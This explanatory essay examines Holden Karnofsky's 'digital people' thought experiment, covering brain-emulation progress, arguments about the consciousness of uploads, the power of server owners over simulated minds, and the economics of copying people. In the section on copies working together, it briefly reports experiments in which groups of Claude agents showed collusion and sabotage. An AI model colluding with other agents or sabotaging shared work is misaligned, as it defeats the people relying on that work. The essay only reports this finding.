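# Holden Karnofsky's digital people thought experiment and its social consequences

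## What are digital people, and could they exist?

A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer and has the moral standing of a human being and at least human ability. The writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in two July 2021 posts on his blog, Cold Takes. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* covers how such people would change the world, and its companion, *Digital People FAQ*, covers what they would be and whether anyone could make them. Both posts start with a computer simulation of you, living in simulated surroundings, that gets hungry, notices the weather and answers the email in its virtual inbox just as you would.

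Karnofsky illustrates the idea with the football player Jerry Rice. The video game Madden NFL 98 contained a crude Rice who ran, caught and dropped the ball, and reacted to tackles roughly as the real one did. Later games had better versions. Karnofsky imagines designers continuing to improve Rice and enlarge the game's world until the virtual Rice gives interviews to virtual reporters, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real man would. Karnofsky holds that this Rice would have a mind that works just like the original's, and would be a digital person.

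The example infers a mind directly from behaviour, a step that researchers in the field would want to examine more carefully. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches the outputs of a brain, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. They imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The perfected video-game Rice could be either. Karnofsky's central case is a mind upload, an emulation that engineers would make by scanning a human brain and recreating it in software.

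Uploads are the easiest digital people to picture, but Karnofsky's definition is broader. It covers roughly any digital entity that has moral value and human rights, and that can deal with its environment at least as skilfully as people do today. He thinks that engineers who understood those two properties well enough might design digital people without imitating a brain. He finds it reasonably likely that digital people will be quite unlike present-day humans by the time they are possible or soon after. He also allows that the two properties might occur in separate entities, with very capable AIs that have no moral value working alongside conscious digital beings that have few skills. Most of what he says would then apply to teams of the two.

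In the main post, Karnofsky assumes that digital people are conscious (which he defends in the FAQ), have human rights, and can do most things humans can. They differ from us in that their operators can copy them, run them faster or slower, and put them in any virtual environment a programmer can build. Doing what humans do would require little exotic technology, since a digital person could steer a robot through its cameras and microphones, or do remote work, including video calls, from a virtual office with a virtual screen and keyboard. Karnofsky considers copying and control much more important than escaping death, the aspect of uploading that popular culture emphasizes. He thinks any technology that let people duplicate minds and gave them extreme control over experience would have similar consequences.

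### The posts and their sources

When he wrote this, Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy, which he had co-founded and which was a large funder of work on AI risk. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, he works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of voluntary safety commitments. These ties are relevant because the case for caring about digital people soon is fundamentally a case about AI.

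The digital people post is the third in a series whose thesis Karnofsky summarises in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He argues that technology could eventually produce a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation, which could be wonderful or terrible. AI could bring about that future this century, so people alive now may get to shape it. Karnofsky uses digital people to illustrate the first part of this argument, showing what a "radically unfamiliar" future might look like. For example, societies of digital people could lock in their rulers or values for very long periods.

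Karnofsky's argument centers on what he calls PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, meaning AI that can do the work of research and invention. For most of history, he says, more resources meant more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. That loop broke about two centuries ago because extra wealth began to make people richer without increasing their number. If AIs could have the ideas, wealth would buy more AIs and the loop would start again. In 2021 Karnofsky thought something like PASTA would more likely than not be developed before 2100. Digital people, or something comparable, would be among the inventions that follow.

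Karnofsky takes much of the detail from *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to forecast a society of mind uploads, or "ems". He borrows several mechanisms from the book. Uploads might run thousands or millions of times faster than biological people. A manager could speed up or slow down whole teams so that each part of a project is finished just in time for the next. A temporary copy could do one job and then retire to a pleasant life at a slow speed that is cheap to run. Karnofsky calls the book unusual and fascinating, but finds it too specific in many places and doubts that a real world of digital people would have much in common with Hanson's. He therefore keeps Hanson's account of what uploads could do and drops most of the account of how they would live, so he has fewer claims to defend but describes the future in less detail.

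### Four steps to a mind upload

Karnofsky says plainly that digital people are not possible today and that they may turn out never to be. His positive case is short. He knows of no reason to think them impossible, and he would bet on mind uploading working eventually, provided that technology keeps advancing and humanity survives. He breaks the job into four steps:

1. Neuroscientists learn to observe the brain thoroughly and work out the key details of what it does.
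2. Programmers write software that simulates those details.
3. A computer runs the software.
4. Designers supply a good enough virtual body and environment, which could be simple, since talking, reading and typing would go a long way.

Karnofsky guesses that the first step is the hard one, calling it "potentially a very long road, but not an endless one". He also guesses that the computers of 2021 might already be capable of the third step.

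Karnofsky's figures for the third step come from a 2020 report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's best guess was that matching the brain's input-output behaviour takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A $10,000 computer could do 10¹⁴ in 2021, so ten of them, costing $100,000, would reach the best guess. Carlsmith's high-end estimate was 10²², which Karnofsky prices at $1 trillion, probably too much to be worth paying until computing gets cheaper.

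These estimates are for reproducing the brain's behaviour, but an upload copies its internal workings. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human-scale brain would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second. This is ten thousand times Carlsmith's best guess and a thousandth of his upper figure. At Karnofsky's 2021 prices, it would cost about $1 billion. Karnofsky guesses that behaviour alone would be enough for consciousness, but concedes that it might not be. He notes that the economic consequences do not depend on whether digital people are conscious.

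Memory is now a tighter constraint than raw speed. The same simulation needs one to three petabytes, and the chips that Zanichelli and colleagues consider hold at most 288 gigabytes each, so just storing one brain would take several thousand of them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong essay written with help from an AI model, estimates that one emulation at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It forecasts 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. At 20,000 per emulation, those would run about 2,000 people and nothing else. Karnofsky's guess about existing hardware therefore looks reasonable for one very expensive person, but the vast populations in his main post would need far cheaper computing or a far more efficient way to simulate a brain.

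### How far brain emulation has come

Researchers have made real progress on the first step since 2021, nearly all of it in small animals. They fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices, image the slices and trace every neuron through the stack. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons and their connections. Karnofsky imagines the same method in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, in which staff at a clinic remove and slice the brain of a friend called Alice, who then wakes on a virtual mountainside without her back pain.

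| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
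| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | tiny clinical samples |

Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The largest complete map is newer and shows the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the map at Google, report in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. They still describe modelling the human brain as out of reach. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells.

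The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen faster than the table suggests, from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will approach $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human connectome to around $100 billion.

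A wiring diagram does not show how the neurons behave, and the outlook for recording that behavior in large brains is much worse than for mapping their wiring. Nobody has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the methods with the widest coverage are usually too slow to catch single nerve impulses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for physical reasons. A living brain, unlike dead tissue, can't be kept under a microscope for years. Their plan is to learn how to infer function from structure in worms, fish and flies, then apply the rules to bigger brains. Nobody knows how to do that yet, or which details matter. Glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits may all be necessary.

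In the best-known attempt to put the pieces together, the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body with 87 joints in March 2026. The simulated fly walked towards food, groomed off virtual dust and fed. The Decoder ran the story as *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more limited system. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory input to the brain model and reads out a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to a fly's body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The team set many of the links between brain and body by hand. Vision barely affects what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the system is still far from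 a simulated person who reacts to virtual hunger.

Computing power has advanced faster than the collection of brain data. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners presented a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex at rest on the Fugaku supercomputer, although no connectome of a mouse cortex exists for such a model to copy. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Karnofsky ranked his own steps the same way four years earlier.

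### Why the timing depends on AI

None of this will produce a human upload in a few decades, and Karnofsky never claimed it would. He wrote in the FAQ that there is no good way to forecast when neuroscience will be ready, and that it did not seem close. He thought digital people might arrive within decades because something else, mainly advanced AI, could come first and speed up all of science, including neuroscience. Slow progress on mouse brains is therefore weak evidence against his dates. A long delay in AI would be strong evidence against them, as would a discovery that brain research is hard to speed up.

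AI is already having the effect he describes on a small scale. Experts needed over 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the software's tracing in the human sample, and the LessWrong author calculates that a whole brain would take 300 billion hours at that rate. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the project lead of the 2025 report, describes a Google tool that now automates this proofreading.

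Other steps are harder to speed up. Even with AI that could do all the intellectual work, the LessWrong author estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and at least 1,000 laboratory staff, after trial runs on mice. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that later realised it had missed a vital molecule could not scan that brain again. Learning is another problem, because microscopes that can resolve a synapse can image it only once, and nobody can watch the same synapse change over days. An upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might be recognisably the same person but drift in mood and character, as people do on long-term medication. The author concludes that uploads are unlikely to come before human-level AI and would probably come a year or more after it. This rough estimate fits Karnofsky's order of events.

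Karnofsky's wider definition includes digital people who aren't copies of anyone. Creating them could be quicker because it wouldn't require a scan, but their designers would have to know what gives a mind moral value. The FAQ's argument that digital people would be conscious is about close copies of humans, so it may not apply to them.

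## Would digital people be conscious, and who would control their world?

If a detailed digital copy of you put a virtual hand on a virtual stove, it would receive the signals that a burning hand sends, cry "Ow!" and jerk the hand away. In the Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky treats whether the copy would feel pain as a question for philosophy, not physics or biology. He believes that a sufficiently detailed and accurate simulation of a human would be conscious, to the same degree as a human and for the same reasons. He finds it hard to give this a probability because it isn't clear exactly what the claim means, but he thinks it is the best conclusion available from academic philosophy of mind. He supports it with two thought experiments.

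### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The first is a version of the philosopher David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a burn hurts. As numbered steps, it runs:

1. Engineers could replace one of your neurons with a digital device that takes in the same signals and sends out the same signals in the same pattern.
2. They could do this to every neuron in turn without changing your behaviour.
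3. If your experience faded along the way and you noticed, you might remark on it, and your behaviour would change.
4. So you would not notice any fading.
5. It is implausible that your experience could vanish while you noticed nothing and carried on as normal.
6. So a brain made entirely of digital neurons would be conscious.
7. Engineers could then take the digital neurons out of your head and feed them their signals directly. This would be a simulation of your brain, running on a computer, and you would still have noticed nothing.
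8. So the simulation would be conscious.

Karnofsky leaves step 5 unstated. The philosopher Robert Long (2022) supplies it in *Digital people* by recasting the story as a reductio. If the digital brain isn't conscious, then consciousness disappeared at some stage, suddenly or gradually, in someone who behaved normally throughout. Long adds that the argument, if it works, shows only that the digital brain has some experience, which might differ from yours. Chalmers has a companion argument that the experience would be the same. If the chips produced a different experience of red, switching between chips and neurons could make the colours flip back and forth in front of you without your noticing.

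Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology whom Long quotes at length, rejects the first two steps. He thinks the argument dates from a time when people saw neurons as switches that trigger other switches. Neurons also take part in the diffusion of small molecules through the brain, respond to blood flow and change with the activity of their genes. If the silicon parts did only the switching, the patient would behave "more and more differently" as the operation went on, and we would not have to believe that human experience survived it. Godfrey-Smith allows that another material might work if it did everything neurons do, but he expects that the usual candidates would not do so.

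Long accepts this as an objection to replacement but not to simulation. A program need not swap neurons for simpler parts. It can model the neurons, blood, glial cells and chemistry in as much detail as necessary, and Godfrey-Smith himself grants that a system built from scratch might do so. In the extreme case, which Long takes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the program would apply quantum mechanics to every particle in the brain and need no biological theory at all. This rescue has a price, because there is no obvious series of small steps from a living brain to such a program, and without one the fading qualia argument doesn't apply. (The extra detail would also take a lot of computing power, which is one reason Long doubts that anyone would build human-like digital people for work.)

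Step 7 has a related weakness. A set of digital neurons is a physical network wired like a brain, whereas an ordinary server runs a brain program on processors wired differently. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to physical causal structure, so under that theory the network could be conscious and the server not. A commenter on Karnofsky's main post pointed out that if the server is not conscious, people who gave up their brains for scanning would be accidentally committing mass suicide.

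### Doubting a copy that reasons as you do

Long therefore rests the case for simulations on Karnofsky's other thought experiment, which he calls the "parity of reasoning" argument:

1. A digital copy of you would reason just as you do, with access to all the same facts.
2. The copy would be convinced that it was conscious. It would stay convinced after seeing proof that it was running on a computer, as you would in its place.
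3. You say that you are conscious, and make observations about your own experience, because of how your brain processes information. The material it is made of plays no part.
4. So the copy would have as much reason as you have to think itself conscious.
5. So nobody who trusts your belief would have a rational basis for rejecting the copy's.

Long thinks this succeeds where the replacement argument failed, because a successful simulation is functionally equivalent to the original almost by definition.

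Steps 1 and 3 come close to assuming the conclusion, so that verdict is too generous. When you burn your hand, your best evidence that you are in pain is the pain. A copy that felt nothing would lack that evidence, however sincerely it complained. Granting that the copy has "all the same facts" therefore means granting that it has the experience, which is the point in dispute. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between the computations a brain performs and the "meat" that performs them. He argues that introspection alone can't settle which of them matters for consciousness. You and your copy would reach the same belief by introspection in either case.

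Under the parity argument, a sceptic still has to accept that two minds can reason identically about their own experience, with one right and the other wrong, and that the difference never affects anything either of them says. This is not absurd, since someone who remembers a childhood holiday and someone with a perfect false memory of it are equally sure they went, though only one did. But a holiday is a past event outside the mind, and it is stranger to be wrong about whether you are feeling anything now. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) require a theory of consciousness to help explain why we have the concept and talk about it, and they reject integrated information theory for failing this test. Anyone who accepts that requirement should find the parity argument strong, but the argument gives others little reason to change their minds.

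Karnofsky also reports that many physicists see the universe as patterns of information, with no deep difference between neurons and processors. This view does little to show that digital people would be conscious. Even if everything is information, a brain and a server simulating it are different physical patterns, and there would still need to be evidence that they share whatever pattern matters for consciousness.

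### What philosophers think

Karnofsky expects his view to be fairly common among philosophers of mind. He cites the PhilPapers Surveys, in which 56.5% of philosophers endorsed physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 27.1% rejected it. He expects the vast majority of physicalists to agree with him because, as he understands it, biological naturalism (the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living things) is a "fringe/unpopular position". He says these expectations are only impressions.

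The 56.5% figure dates from 2009. The survey ran again in late 2020 with a broader group of philosophers and some more relevant questions, but the results came out after Karnofsky's post.

| Question in 2020 | Leading answers |
|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | yes 51.9%, no 32.1% |
| What is consciousness? | functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | yes 39.2%, no 26.8% |
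| If a digital emulation replaced your brain, would you survive? | survival 27.5%, death 54.2% |
| If a teletransporter rebuilt you from new matter, would you survive? | survival 35.2%, death 40.1% |

None of these questions is quite Karnofsky's. The uploading result looks bad for him, but it is mostly about personal identity, since a philosopher can think both that an upload would feel pain and that you would be dead. The AI result is closer and shows more support than opposition, but nothing like a consensus. The answers on consciousness show a gap in his inference from physicalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so many of them should accept that a simulation could be conscious. Identity theorists are also physicalists, but they hold that experiences are certain physical states of the brain, which a computer might not have.

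The label "fringe" is also out of date. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), biological naturalism has recently been gaining ground as an alternative to the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Its best-known defender is the neuroscientist Anil Seth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his 2025 paper as arguing that consciousness exists to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself alive. This directly challenges Long's defence, because a program can model falling blood sugar in full detail without putting the server it runs on at any risk of starving.

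Other versions of biological naturalism leave more room for conscious machines. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that biological naturalism can be read as functionalism about organisms, with self-maintenance as one of the functions that count, and that other materials might be able to perform these functions. It also describes the position of Milinkovic and Aru, who think consciousness may need a brain-like style of computation, in which processes at different scales can't be separated and the energy supply shapes the computation. Some future machine might compute that way, but today's digital computers don't, and Karnofsky's digital people are software for digital computers. The weak point in Milinkovic and Aru's position is the link between this style of computation and consciousness, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025)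 finds they leave "somewhat implicit". Leonard Dung has also replied to Seth in a commentary called *Why I Am Not a Biological Naturalist*. Karnofsky's view remains respectable, but he can't support it by appealing to the number of people who share it.

### If the copy is not conscious, or not you

Much of Karnofsky's argument, including parts unrelated to economics, would hold even if digital people were not conscious. Researchers could still learn about human behaviour by studying unconscious copies. The copies would believe they were conscious, since the people they simulate do, and could still spread through space and build lasting societies around their values. Karnofsky expects that their numbers and productivity would let them decide the long-run future, including that of biological humans. The stakes would be lower, because the experiences of most of the galaxy's population "didn't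 matter", but still high. Politics would also be awkward, because billions of voters would demand protection from suffering they could not feel.

Karnofsky's FAQ says a digital copy of you would "sort of" be you, "but it doesn't really matter much." In *What counts as death?*, he explains that, like the philosopher Derek Parfit, he thinks there is no deep self that lasts through a life. On this view, he in an important sense stops existing every moment, and someone with his memories, personality and projects takes over. He cares about these future selves much as he cares about friends. He would care about copies of himself the same way, and in that sense he would be all of them. In another sense he would be none of them, just as he isn't his future self. He would treat being vaporised and rebuilt somewhere else as ordinary travel. He presents these views as how things feel to him and doesn't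 claim great confidence in them.

This view lets him avoid a problem that *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises for uploading. People usually want to upload in order to survive. Following Parfit, the paper argues that survival matters only if identity is a further fact beyond our physical and psychological features, but that uploading could preserve you only if identity is just a pattern of those features. Karnofsky accepts that identity is a pattern and gives up survival as a motive. He says he doesn't care all that much about his future selves existing as an end in itself, and cares more about the relationships and projects that would stop without them, which a copy could continue.

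Personal identity probably matters more than "not much" for how a digital world begins. If scanning still destroys the brain, the 54% of philosophers who see uploading as death would presumably refuse to be scanned. The first digital people might then come mainly from the dying and from people who share Karnofsky's outlook. Bostrom and Shulman share it, and compare waking as an emulation to waking from a coma.

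### Whoever runs the server

A digital person sees, hears and feels only what the virtual environment supplies. In the main post, Karnofsky describes this as almost the logical endpoint of technology, which has always given people more control over their surroundings. Digital people who controlled their own environment, or had someone kind in charge of it, could live without hunger, disease or debilitating pain. They would need nothing material except computing power. The software could also make violence impossible by never transmitting the signals of a punch or a gunshot.

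The same arrangement gives whoever runs the environment "almost unlimited control" over the people inside. An operator who can prevent all violence can also inflict it on people who have no way to escape. Karnofsky imagines that if server owners were allowed to run whatever they liked, people might experiment on digital copies, force them to work, or release them as open-source files for anyone to abuse. Both posts link, as a warning, to "Lena", a very short story by the British writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm. The story is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first working scan of a human brain, that of a researcher named Miguel Acevedo. He approves the early copies, but courts then rule that he has no right to control how others use the scan, and it becomes the most widely copied mind in the world.

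### The protections in Karnofsky's scenario

The FAQ also describes a happier transition, which Karnofsky deliberately made optimistic and familiar. Uploading becomes available at a modest price, and a few tens of thousands of people make copies of themselves. The copies live on a privately owned server among simple offices, apartments and parks. They take jobs, email the people they were copied from (who evidently survived the scan unharmed), marry, and have children whose minds blend those of both parents. They also copy themselves, and eventually far outnumber biological humans. "Prescient regulation" gives digital people full legal rights from the start, and nobody owns them.

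Each digital copy starts with a prepaid contract that keeps them running until at least 100 years after their original's birth. For the copy of a 40-year-old, that means at least 60 years. After the contract ends, the owner may switch off anyone who can't pay for more. But the FAQ mentions only calendar time, so a company could honour the contract by running someone so slowly that 60 years felt like a week. Running fast is also dangerous. At a thousand times human speed, 60 years would feel like 60,000, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that if revolutions and expropriations happened at their usual intervals in digital time, a society would go through an enormous number of them in one human lifespan.

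Digital people must also receive full information about their situation and know how to contact key people. They cannot independently check what they are told, since every message reaches them through the server. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, show how badly this could go with a story about an emulation called Emma. To make sure she is safe, her makers repeatedly trick her into believing she has escaped into the real world, watch what she does, then erase her memory and adjust her mind. They also find that she is most productive at office work when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. Karnofsky's contract rule does not cover Emma, because her makers built her from the scans of thousands of volunteers and she has no single original with a date of birth.

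The first environment has to be free of violence and suffering, with plenty of virtual food and some money in the bank. After that, the owner may not change it significantly without the consent of those affected. This rule doesn't protect people's minds, and an owner who can restore people from backups could easily manipulate them into consenting. One commenter on the main post described backing someone up, talking to them, and restoring the backup repeatedly until you know exactly what to say to get your way. Karnofsky broadly agreed with the comment, and he told a reader of the Cold Takes FAQ that the ability to edit minds would probably come soon after the ability to simulate them. Emma's makers edit her until her new values feel like her own, and she would presumably consent to anything they wanted.

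Finally, the owner must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing. This protects against endless torture, but only if the torturer can't block the request. The scenario doesn't require the owner to delete the person's file, so someone could run it again later. It also doesn't include a right to move to another company's server, which would be a less drastic check on bad owners.

These rules are also temporary, because large groups of digital people can found virtual states that write and change their own laws. The main post describes how one such state could repeal basic rights and become a permanent dictatorship.

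### Inspecting computers and limiting copies

A commenter named Frank argued that only a world government watching every capable computer could prevent disaster, and that such a government would itself be dangerous. Karnofsky replied that it isn't obvious that bad outcomes are more likely than good ones. He thought that if enough digital people were committed to human rights, they would have a good chance of broadly succeeding, even if they missed some cases of abuse. Greater wealth and better social science might help too. But he underrates how much abuse one missed case could involve, since someone could copy a single stolen file to create a million prisoners.

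Bostrom and Shulman are closer to Frank. Their proposals are very tentative, but they think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. They want something like child protection services for minds that an abuser could create and imprison in secret. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind with full access that reports any crime and then discards its memory of the visit. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. They concede that encryption might make some things easier to hide. Who sends the inspectors also matters, because a government with access to every server would have the same power over the inhabitants that the rules are meant to take from server owners.

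They also rely less on consent than Karnofsky's scenario does. They say that an AI that can give informed consent shouldn't work without it, but that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to the terms. They would therefore regulate which minds people may create and try to avoid creating any likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created. They suggest letting a saved earlier version of a person review and veto later changes to that person's mind, to guard against tampering.

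Bostrom and Shulman's proposals differ most from Karnofsky's scenario on copying. They hold that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, but they don't conclude that every copy should get a vote. Once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, they argue, a society has to restrict the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote, and copies from an illegal batch might have to accept less political power. In Karnofsky's scenario, digital people may copy themselves whenever they can meet the requirements for a new digital person, chiefly a long server contract. Each copy has full rights, so a rich enough candidate could legally buy an election by making copies.

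## Would copying people speed up the economy and the study of human behaviour?

Copying people could transform an economy. Before he wrote about digital people, Karnofsky considered copying on its own in *The Duplicator*, named after a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one Calvin into two identical ones. Karnofsky's version can instantly copy anyone, as they are now or as they were on some earlier date. It can make any number of copies, but each one costs something to make. Karnofsky thinks much of today's economy depends on the scarce time of people who are hard to replace. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for co-inventing the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, while other copies took up physics or computer science.

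### How copying restores the feedback loop

In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (machines, energy and everything else that isn't labour) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. People supply both labour and the ideas that raise productivity, so growth keeps accelerating as long as extra output leads to more people. Karnofsky thinks this feedback loop fits the last 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes an open debate about the data. The loop stopped with the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Children take a lot of time and energy to raise, and many years to mature. The Duplicator would produce a trained adult at once, so the loop could start again.

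Karnofsky illustrates this with a small economy. In the first year, 100 people produce 100 units. Every 10 units are enough to make one copy, and the 100 people have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. His published text rounds the later figures and gives the rest in a spreadsheet. The table shows a reconstruction of the example, which assumes that productivity growth rises in proportion to the population.

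| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth | Total output without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 115.5 | 15.5% | 105 |
| 3 | 121.6 | 1.11 | 134.6 | 16.6% | 110.3 |
| 4 | 135 | 1.18 | 158.7 | 17.8% | 115.8 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 33% | 155 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,429 | 97% | 198 |

Growth stays at 5% a year without copying but rises with it, for two reasons. A larger population has more ideas, so the second year's ideas raise productivity by 5.5% instead of 5%. Each person also produces more, so they can pay for more copies at the same price. Output is almost doubling every year by year 15, reaches about 8 billion units in year 20, and becomes too large for a spreadsheet to hold in year 26. Karnofsky compares this with a population that grows exponentially regardless of output, which a spreadsheet can handle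 for about 1,000 years.

Infinite output is impossible, and Karnofsky expects growth to stop when the economy runs out of atoms, energy or something else. Before then, he thinks an economy with a Duplicator could double in size every year or even every month, whereas today's economy takes a few decades to double.

The example depends heavily on its assumption that a copy costs what one person initially produces in ten years. Copying a digital person's file would be almost free, but each copy would need its own computing power. At Karnofsky's 2021 prices, the hardware for a detailed brain simulation would cost about $1 billion. Someone who produces $100,000 a year would need 10,000 years to pay for that. Computing would have to become about a thousand times cheaper before copying was as profitable as in the example.

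### Speed, temporary copies and missing bodies

Running digital people faster has an advantage over making more of them. In a year, one person working at ten times normal speed does as much work as ten people at normal speed, but the fast worker can finish a project whose steps must be done in order. Speed would probably cost extra, as it already does with AI. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), customers can pay double for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster.

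A digital person could use temporary copies to make hundreds of attempts at a problem. Karnofsky suggests keeping only the most successful version and copying it many times. This should work well when success is easy to check, as with a proof or software. It is riskier in areas such as investing, where the best of several hundred results may be mostly luck and every later copy would inherit that investor's confidence.

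Copies would also have to work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clearly defined request and result. They have more trouble working with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Copies of a person would at least share decades of memories and habits of working with others, but the experiments suggest that copies of the same mind don't automatically work well together.

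Digital people would have no bodies, so they might be poor substitutes for humans in physical jobs or in work that requires meeting clients in person. Karnofsky considers this limitation minor because the loop only requires that digital people produce more computers. In an endnote to the collected series on Cold Takes, he writes that robots could mine the metal and manufacture the parts, digital people could do the research and design entirely in software, and better solar panels could supply the energy.

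This argument depends on very capable robots. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said that AI was not making the same kind of progress in robotics as in software, and that taking the cap off a water bottle might be among the hardest tasks to automate. Until robots improved, digital people would have to direct human miners and factory workers, and the number of those workers can't be doubled in a month. The lack of bodies therefore seems a more serious problem than he allows, at least at the start.

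### Harder ideas and slower steps

The first ideas in a field are usually the easiest to find. Karnofsky compares innovation to mining because each discovery leaves less for the next person to find. In a footnote to *The Duplicator*, he concedes that a growing population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

Growth in his small economy would speed up even if new ideas became harder to find. If the extra people did no more than keep productivity growing at 5% a year, total growth would rise from 15.5% to 16.0% and then 16.6%, because richer people could afford more copies. The acceleration would disappear if the price of a copy rose as fast as output per person, for example because everyone was competing for the same few chip factories. Physical limits on making computers therefore threaten the argument more than a shortage of ideas does.

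Karnofsky discusses a broader version of this problem in *Weak point in "most important century"*. His series relies on AI that automates everything needed for scientific progress, but AI might automate only 99% of it. AIs might propose experiments they can't run, or run experiments but be unable to get the results past a regulator. Even if they could do all the work, they might have to wait for real-world experiments to finish. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was the best objection to the whole thesis.

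How much the last 1% matters depends on how long it takes. If it accounts for 1% of the time a research project takes now, automating everything else could make research up to 100 times as fast, which would still be explosive. If waiting for cells to grow, factories to open and officials to reply takes a quarter of the time, research could become at most four times as fast.

Karnofsky replies that AI would not have to automate the whole economy, and that automating the development of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough. He also thinks a huge population of AI researchers could find ways around many bottlenecks, for example by simulating experiments. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that energy and AI might be among the hardest fields to automate. Karnofsky answers that the hardest jobs to automate are probably those that depend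 on trust or regulation, and that a scientist might be easier to replace than a teacher.

Karnofsky makes a strong case that copying people could speed up research done on a computer, in fields such as mathematics and software. His case for a whole economy that doubles every month is much weaker, because his list of activities to automate also includes mines, factories and power plants, and he admits that he has not shown in detail how to automate each one.

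### Would AI make digital people unnecessary?

Karnofsky expects advanced AI to come first and help invent digital people. Long argues in *Digital people* that, in that case, AI would probably leave digital people with little paid work, because it could do tasks like answering emails in whatever way was most efficient, without the expense of simulating a brain's biology. Long allows that people might still create digital people for immortality or social science.

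Karnofsky's partial answer is that any technology for duplicating minds would have similar consequences. This answer works well for economic growth, because AI of the kind he calls PASTA could also restart the loop. But then AI would cause the boom, and digital people would arrive during it as one of its products. The answer doesn't work for social science, because a researcher who wants to know how moving house affects people has to study people.

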